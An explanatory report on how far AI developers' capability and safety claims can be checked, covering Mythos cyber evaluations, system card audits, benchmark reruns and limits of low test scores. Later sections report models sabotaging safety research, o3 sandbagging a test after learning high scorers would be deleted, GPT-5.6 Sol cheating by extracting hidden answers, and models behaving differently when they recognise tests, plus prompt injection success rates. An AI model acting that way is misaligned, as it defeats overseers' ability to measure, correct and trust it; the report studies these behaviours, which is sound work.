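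The claim of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities also rested on a small sample at first. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic normally sends the most severe findings to reviewers first, so these reports may not have been typical. A later update covered 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, most of them assessed by six outside security firms. Of these, 90.6% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. A reader who trusted the earlier 89% figure would probably have expected reviewers to confirm about nine in ten serious ratings. Even at the lower rate, the 6,202 findings in open-source software that the model had rated as serious would include almost 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, so "thousands" was a reasonable estimate.

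Few of these vulnerabilities have been fixed. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 26,153 claimed findings five months into the project. Only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger, where 202 were marked as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Someone has to check each report, tell the maintainer and wait for a fix, so slow repairs don't show that the findings were wrong, but they keep most of the evidence out of public view. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security researcher Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

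### Government tests and a confusion of checkpoints

The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview directly. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes exercises in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

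The institute also tested models on a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%).

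The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, so the test did not support journalists' claims that the model could break into anything.

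Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. But the institute later reported three complete successes in ten attempts with a different checkpoint, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI found that people had been using one name for both an "early" internal checkpoint and the much stronger "April" version that Glasswing participants received.

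This confusion explains much of the dispute. Many sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general release, scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity tests. Some of those comparisons used the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used the April checkpoint, but on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid any difference between them. The sceptics often quoted their numbers correctly but were wrong to apply them to the model that Anthropic was restricting. The institute's first post called the model only "Mythos Preview", so readers could not have known that a stronger checkpoint existed.

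### The evidence on exploit development

Harder tests released after the launch mostly supported Anthropic's claim about exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two that academics led. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known and repaired flaws in the software that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser. Across its attempts, Mythos Preview reached the highest level, in which the attacker can run any code they like inside that software, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one reached that level on two flaws using a proprietary set of tools.

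This result answers two of the objections to the Firefox test. The model succeeded on 21 different flaws, which it couldn't have done by repeating the same two tricks. ExploitBench also kept an important internal protection switched on. However, success in ExploitBench means control of a single browser tab, and a real attacker would usually have to get past further barriers to control the computer. Anthropic said in April that the model had also got past those barriers in one case, but it withheld that exploit.

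ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in many programs. In its main version, with security protections switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Many of the flaws can't be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI, drawing on estimates from the benchmark's creators, put the maximum possible score at about 584, so Mythos Preview achieved roughly a quarter of the maximum.

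Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and estimated how many months earlier each model reached its score than the trend since early 2025 would predict. By this estimate, the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. Mythos Preview still seems to have been clearly ahead of the trend, since even the low end of its interval is 3 months.

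This evidence is not fully independent of Anthropic. The company ran its own models on both new tests, and it had helped to develop one of the benchmarks behind the large jump in Epoch AI's index. But ExploitBench's creators received the complete records of the attempts and verified the results, and the UK institute's tests, which Anthropic did not run, also put Mythos Preview ahead of its predecessor. Outside evidence has largely confirmed that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, but not that it could routinely defeat a well-defended target.

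### The evidence on finding vulnerabilities

It is much harder to say how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws. When Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in June, no public test of this skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch looked instead at the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

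The timing suggests that Mythos Preview contributed to April's rise in recorded vulnerabilities, but the organisations were also searching much harder. Anthropic had offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits for the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Organisations also record vulnerabilities some time after finding them, so part of the increase may come from work that began before the launch. Comparing these organisations with similar ones that spent as much on searching but had no access to Mythos Preview would help to separate these explanations.

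Epoch AI collected accounts from companies in the project, which were favourable but mixed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but it credited OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. These companies knew their own software and could check the findings, so their reports deserve more weight than the general endorsements in Anthropic's launch material. But they had received free use of the model and had let the project use their names.

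The best-known negative result came from curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on daniel.haxx.se that he received a Mythos report in May listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms, and the other was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the AI tools he already used, which had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

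Epoch AI treated curl as one of the hardest cases because developers had already searched its code thoroughly, and suggested that earlier tools might have found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found. Later events make this explanation less convincing. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort after the Mythos report led to fixes for 18 vulnerabilities in one release, four of medium severity. By November, curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in 2026. So curl still contained many flaws in May, and the Mythos scan missed most of them.

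That could mean that the model was no better than its rivals, or that nobody had used it intensively. Stenberg never had direct access. Someone else ran what he called an initial scan and sent him the report, and he didn't ask how much computing it had used. One scan by one person is weak evidence about the most a model can do. A reader of Stenberg's post suggested running Mythos on an older version of curl to see how many of the flaws later found by other tools it would catch. Stenberg left that to others. With several runs and an equal budget for each model, that test would be a much fairer comparison than anything published so far.

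Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were already good at it too. It thought the new model was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This would still matter in practice, because people have to check every report. Stenberg's post gives some support to the claim about false alarms, since the Mythos report also described about twenty ordinary bugs and he found barely any false positives among them.

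Curl later provided contrary evidence on severity. In November, daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reported on 45 vulnerabilities claimed by a free scanning service that Anthropic runs. Curl's developers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but the scanner had greatly overstated how many threatened security. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the result isn't firm evidence against Mythos Preview. It remains unclear how much of an advance Mythos Preview is in finding vulnerabilities, as distinct from exploiting them.

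## What a reader can check in a system card

The dispute over Mythos Preview became much clearer once outsiders ran their own tests. Most people who rely on a system card can't do that, so how much of it they can check depends on what the company reported about each test.

### Checking one score

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two forms of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The test, developed by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images.

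To check that comparison, a reader would need at least seven pieces of information.

| What a reader needs | What Anthropic gives in its account of the test |
|---|---|
| Model version | An earlier "helpful-only" version, not the final Mythos 5 |
| Test questions | A one-line description and no example |
| Prompts and tools | A reference to earlier cards |
| Number of attempts | No figure |
| Scoring rule | "Multiple-choice", with no word on whether a question can have several right answers |
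| Comparison group | The experts' average, but nothing about who they were |
| Uncertainty | No margin of error in the text |

Anthropic says it described the test in detail in earlier cards and hasn't changed how it runs it, so a patient reader could fill some of these gaps. The scoring rule is worth looking up because it can change how models compare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that VCT has an easier form, in which the model picks one right answer, and a harder one, in which it must pick all of them. OpenAI used the easier form for its o3 model, which scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio gave both models the harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

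The experts' average comes from the harder form, which Reed and colleagues list for Anthropic's 2025 Claude Opus 4 card. If Anthropic has used the same method since, its comparison of Mythos 5 with experts is fair. A reader has to combine several documents to reach even this conditional conclusion.

The missing margin of error matters only when scores are close. If the test had 300 questions and the model answered each once, the margin would be roughly 0.06 either way. Mythos 5's lead over the experts is far larger than that. Its score was 0.01 below Mythos Preview's, too small a difference to be meaningful, and 0.09 above Opus 4.8's, which would be only just too large to attribute to chance.

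Even a perfectly documented score may not support the claim based on it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. A high VCT score supports the claim that a model knows a lot about solving problems in a virology laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could guide a novice through making a virus. Anthropic called the automated tests one indicator among several, and would have treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds, by default. Because Anthropic's case didn't rest on the score, a reader who can't verify the 0.56 loses little.

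### How often companies give the details

Several researchers have counted how often published claims come with enough information to check them. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether a reader could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on six aspects of reproducibility and found that only 21% (about 13) were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to what the test required.

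Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the actual share could be between about 13% and 33%. A claim that fails the audit may still be true.

Mahule's larger audit, *From Claims to Compliance*, found a higher share, using a different scale and mostly different documents. Mahule rated 38.1% of 412 claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Most of the documents were model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and these are usually much shorter than the leading companies' system cards. The breakdown by type of claim is more useful here than the total. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported.

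One reason may be that many cards contain little about safety that anyone could test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that anyone can run on their own computers. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety information. Often this was just a disclaimer, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested for harm or what it had found. More popular models did not have fuller documentation.

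Reed and colleagues looked more closely at three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025. They checked the chemical and biological tests in each against STREAM, a checklist of what a company should disclose about such a test. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, and all three researchers settled disagreements together. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

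Together, the three companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but they met far fewer for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests, and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4, and Google 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the companies gave an example question or a full account of its elicitation, so readers could not judge whether a test had drawn out the model's full ability. No company said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

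Omissions like these can change what a reader believes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed moderate progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder form of VCT than the model did. Google was the only one of the three companies to give labelled confidence intervals for its VCT score. Each company could have improved its report considerably by adopting practices from the other two.

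These scores deserve some caution because Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published, and they acknowledge that applying it takes subjective judgement. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 partly supports this, though its detail is uneven. For one test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic reported eight attempts per model, a two-hour limit, the computing resources, both scoring measures and a comparison with 57 people, but it gave almost none of these details for VCT.

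*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them.

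Some of that gap may come from the method. Reuel and colleagues drew on a shared repository of results, so a setting that a company published elsewhere would probably count as missing if nobody had entered it there. A missing setting doesn't make a score wrong, but it means that an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the company exaggerated or ran the test differently. Outsiders seldom have a second score to compare, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

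### Rerunning a benchmark

Epoch AI has compared companies' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own. It ran the questions on the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI got 84.5%. xAI had reported 87.5% for Grok 4, and Epoch AI got 87%. The largest gap in a company's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta had reported 69.8% and Epoch AI got 67%. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant.

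Each of Epoch AI's scores has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so this analysis could miss a company that had added three points to its score. Averaging across companies gives a more precise estimate. The scores that seven companies reported for themselves were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. This average leaves out Mistral, for which Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points, so any general inflation on this test was probably small.

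This is good evidence that companies report such scores honestly. Even Meta, which tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, reported a reasonably accurate score on a test that anyone could repeat.

Reuel and colleagues found much less agreement. Where several organisations had reported on the same model and measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The two findings are compatible because a multiple-choice science test leaves little room for differences in method, while a coding test can depend heavily on the tools and time a model gets. Scores can therefore differ even when no one has inflated them.

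A rerun also repeats any flaw in the test. If a model had seen the GPQA questions during training, a problem called *contamination*, Epoch AI would have got the same inflated score as the company. Matching scores show that the company reported its result accurately, but not that the model is as good at science as the result suggests.

### Why accurate scores don't vouch for safety judgements

Companies have a strong incentive to report GPQA scores accurately. The questions are available, the answers are fixed and the model is on sale, so an outsider could expose an exaggeration quickly and cheaply. Outsiders can't check a safety judgement this way, so an exaggerated one is harder to expose.

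Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the higher weapons threshold, despite some evidence that it had. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, used the model to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic called this result the strongest single piece of evidence that the model had reached CB-2, because it suggested that the model could substitute for rare expertise.

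Anthropic still decided the model fell short, mainly because it was weak at coming up with new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A reader could accept every result in the card and reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, since six teams are very few and Anthropic has no formula for weighing their results against the model's weaknesses. Outsiders also can't repeat most of the work, because it required panels of specialists and versions of the model that Anthropic doesn't sell.

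A mistake in the same card shows how little the test results constrain the final wording. For 16 days after publication, Anthropic's summary rated the risk from misalignment "low", while the main text rated it "very low". Anthropic then corrected the summary and noted the change in a public log. The mistake made the model look more dangerous, so it was not an attempt to make the model look safer. But a reader who noticed it could not have worked out from the evidence which rating Anthropic meant.

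### A reassuring headline

A system card's summary matters because few people read the rest. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card is 319 pages long, and even a reviewer writing a series on such cards reported skipping parts of it (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The Norwegian research institute Simula compared this card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had reported several worse safety results, but quietly and "beneath a reassuring headline". Simula considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Readers can check all three of Simula's examples against the card.

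Its first example is that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which had the models act as AI research assistants. Mythos 5 actively continued sabotaging the research in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8.

Simula's published summary omits an important condition. The institute gave the model a record of earlier steps in which it had supposedly already begun the sabotage. Without such a record, Mythos 5 never sabotaged anything. Simula also described the behaviour as working against attempts to evaluate the model itself, which is not quite what the institute tested. The institute was unsure what the result means for real use but called the increase "noteworthy", partly because a model might drift into small misdeeds and then continue.

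Anthropic printed the institute's findings at length, about 130 pages into the card. The card's opening summary called Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in its behaviour, and the launch page, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. This may be true of Anthropic's broad automated tests, but on the institute's test the rate was 14 times that of Opus 4.8. Neither the summary nor the launch page mentioned this increase.

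Simula's second example is *prompt injection*, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic opened its section on the subject by calling the Mythos models its most resilient to date and Fable 5 its most robust model on general release. The attack success rates below, for models using extended reasoning, are more mixed.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
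|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark, success within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, no extra safeguards | 0.45% | 0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use, no extra safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Web browsing, no extra safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Web browsing, safeguards in use at launch | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Web browsing, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at coding and computer use, but worse than Mythos Preview on everything except the outside benchmark. In web browsing with the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8, which was also on general release. So Anthropic's statement about Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was not true of every use at launch. Anthropic acknowledged next to the browsing results that Mythos 5 remained behind Opus 4.8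 and Mythos Preview. It said it planned to deploy the updated safeguards, which stopped every attack in the test.

In the opening summary, Anthropic mentioned the coding and computer-use results and highlighted the record score on the outside benchmark, but left out web browsing. In the body of the card, Anthropic warned that tests built on fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and acknowledged that its models had been near the best possible score on that benchmark for several releases. The summary most prominently featured the test that Anthropic considered least informative, so Simula's criticism seems fair here.

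The third example, conversations about suicide and self-harm, is the weakest. In longer conversations, without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, down from 70% for Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of 13 or 14 points, so the drop could be chance, though Anthropic's own specialists also judged the new model slightly weaker. Anthropic reported these regressions in the opening summary. It also said that it had largely fixed the problem in its app, where Fable 5 scored 96% compared with 85% for Opus 4.8. Developers who build on the model don't get the app's instructions automatically, so their users could receive appropriate responses at a rate closer to 54%.

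Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and how its models compare with competitors'. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and had limited Fable 5's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users.

### Missing and late cards

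Even a poorly documented card gives critics something to examine. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed at the Seoul summit to being open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. According to Fortune, xAI did not reply when asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

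Hendrycks's reply should probably have made outsiders more suspicious, though it was meant to reassure them, because until then they could suppose that xAI had no results to publish. The need to keep dangerous details secret would hardly explain why xAI didn't publish even a short summary. By the time of Grok 4.1, it was publishing a system card.

Fortune reported that two other companies, Google and OpenAI, had released models before publishing the accompanying cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a brief card in April. The report that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June. A late card can still help researchers, but by then customers have started using the model and journalists have written their launch stories, mostly from the company's own marketing.

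Laws now require some disclosure, but Chae and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's transparency law apply mainly to models trained with more than a set amount of computation (10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California). Developers of smaller models can often choose whether to publish anything about safety.

### Whether harsh reading punishes openness

Simula could criticize Anthropic's regressions only because Anthropic had published them, including an unflattering result from a government institute. Nobody could have written the same analysis of Grok 4 at its launch. If critics mainly target what companies disclose, a company can avoid criticism by disclosing less, and a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer than it is.

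If readers were lenient about system cards, a company could earn a reputation for openness by publishing 300 pages, whatever they contained. Criticism can also help the company's own staff, who rely on much of the same evidence and may want to believe the conclusions drawn from it.

There is little evidence on how companies respond to criticism of their system cards. Anthropic withdrew some contamination details, perhaps to avoid criticism, but its reasons are unknown. Despite frequent hostile reviews, its cards have kept growing, from 244 pages for Opus 4.8 to 319 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The added length is weak evidence of greater openness, since a more capable model needs more tests and a longer card may be harder to check.

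Chaudhury's method assesses only the claims companies make, so a company that makes none can't do badly. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports partly because other companies had published too little to assess, so their low scores went to some of the most forthcoming developers. A headline about unverifiable claims can easily give the impression that these audits rank companies by openness, which neither was meant to do.

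*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises using only their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some of them may have had excellent security but never described it, so the scores are a poor measure of how safe the companies are. But this scoring method does give companies a reason to publish more.

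## Why a low test score may not show a low capability

A model may still be able to do something it failed to do in a test, even if the company ran the test honestly, published every detail and reported the right score. This matters because companies rely partly on such failures when they decide to release a model. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, calls testing before release the core method of judging a model's safety.

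People usually reason that if a model scores low on a test, it can't do the task, and so the risk is low. The first inference holds only if the testers drew out about as much skill as a determined user would, their scoring rule separated real failures from successes, and the model tried as hard as it would outside the test. The second holds only if the harm depends on the skill they tested, and neither a human partner nor later tools could supply what the model lacks.

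How much a low score proves depends on how often a capable model would also score low. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is 50% likely to have a dangerous skill, and models without the skill score low 95% of the time. If the testers are good and a capable model would score low only 5% of the time, a low score should make her 95% confident that the model lacks the skill. If the testers are careless and a capable model would score low 60% of the time, the same score should make her only 61% confident. Even the careless test raises her confidence slightly, which fits the argument in Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that ignoring imperfect tests is as much a mistake as trusting them.

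For some dangers, companies no longer rely on low scores to argue that the risk is low. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks related to CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. For CB-1, Anthropic instead argues that its safeguards keep the risk low. It still argues that the model isn't capable enough to reach the higher threshold, CB-2, so the assumptions behind that claim matter a great deal.

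### Testers who get too little out of a model

Several companies have published scores that were far below what their models could do. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If 0.15 were the model's chance of success on a single attempt, eight independent attempts would be enough to raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about that level.

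Both scores are valid, but the single-attempt score is the better guide when the user can't tell a good result from a bad one, or when a failure has serious consequences. Someone doing AI research can usually run several attempts and keep the best, so the higher score better reflects what the model can do for them.

Meta concluded from its own cybersecurity tests that a model had no dangerous hacking ability. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests were not good evidence of that.

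A third case shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test. On part of a benchmark for AI research engineering, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 with its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 with the older model. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores for that model was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. These are selected bad cases from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how common the problem was.

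Recent system cards describe more effort to find a model's best performance. For its biological tests of Opus 5, Anthropic ran several checkpoints, including a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score that any of them achieved on each test. Reporting the highest score on a test of dangerous skills makes the model look more dangerous, which is against the company's interest. Anthropic also ran a version of its RNA design test in which the model could read eight earlier graded attempts and had 24 hours of computer time to improve on them, which is closer to how a serious user would work.

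Anthropic's testing effort was still uneven. It ran only automated biological tests on Opus 5, and held no trials with human experts, because it judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. It ran no dedicated exercise on chemical weapons.

Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many of the automated tests, so Anthropic needed other evidence to conclude that Opus 5 was the weaker model and fell short of CB-2. Some came from a small trial in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project on its own. The goal was 30 designs that would bind to one protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one run, Opus 5 delivered 17 and gave up on part of the goal, and in another it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic found that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

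This trial is more realistic than a set of short questions, but failing it, like a low score, may not show a low capability. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 once and an early checkpoint of Opus 5 twice. A scientist who saw the model stuck in a loop would probably have interrupted it, so the trial may have measured how well Opus 5 works unsupervised more than how much it could help a skilled team. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. It also says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone", even for experts who have used one for a long time.

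### How the scoring rule can change the answer

METR summarises a model's skill as a *time horizon*. It gives the model tasks, measures how long each takes a skilled human, and estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

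When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

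| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same test, yet the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

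Counting cheating as failure gives a fair measure of how often the model does a task properly, but it underestimates the model's skill if the model could also have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overestimates skill, since finding the answer in a hidden file can be much easier than working it out. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The interval around the resulting 71-hour estimate runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate is nearly useless.

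METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which the test should have been able to detect.

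An earlier METR evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gave a more trustworthy result. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This agreed with its staff's impressions of the model, with tasks they had scored by hand and with improvements on other benchmarks. If the scoring rule had a serious fault, the estimate would probably have conflicted with at least one of these.

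A time horizon can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's day of work. The horizon is based on human times closer to those of a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project, and most of the tasks are cleanly specified software work. A reader assessing risk therefore has to correct for errors of unknown size in both directions.

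### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance in a test. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so evidence of evaluation awareness is not evidence of sandbagging. In tests of behaviour, the usual worry is instead that a model which recognises the test will behave better than it would elsewhere.

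Sandbagging has occurred in contrived settings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to O'Brien, the model worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to protect itself. The anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but in a scenario of this kind OpenAI found misbehaviour in 10.8% of runs by the released o3, up from 1.7% for a version that predated its safety training. The released model did not misbehave in most runs, even though the testers had given it a motive.

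In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a model increasingly wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment over an experimental stretch of training meant to improve its skills, before any safety training. It did so in 2% of test runs at the start of this training and in 20.6% by the end. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that results like this make tests much less informative. If a model mentions the test in 20% of runs, Hobbhahn points out, it is unclear how far to trust the other 80%.

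But the increase was on tests of behaviour. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the rate on capability tests stayed at zero throughout this training. The rise to 20.6% is therefore a reason to be suspicious when a model behaves well, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding dangerous skills. A broader kind of reasoning, about how someone might score or monitor the model's work, did increase on both kinds of test.

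There is fairly good evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its remarks about testing from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model talked less about tests and misbehaved more. But the effect did not appear in one of OpenAI's scenarios, where a model reasoned more and more about oversight during training yet misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

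Longer training alone may make a model more likely to say that it is being tested. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions of an open model that were the same except that one had about three more weeks of one training stage. The version trained for longer said about twice as often that it was being tested. They also cite research by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that links such statements to inflated safety results.

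How often a model mentions that it is being tested is a poor guide to how often it can tell. O'Brien reports the institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who tracked only these mentions would have thought that the newer model recognised tests less often.

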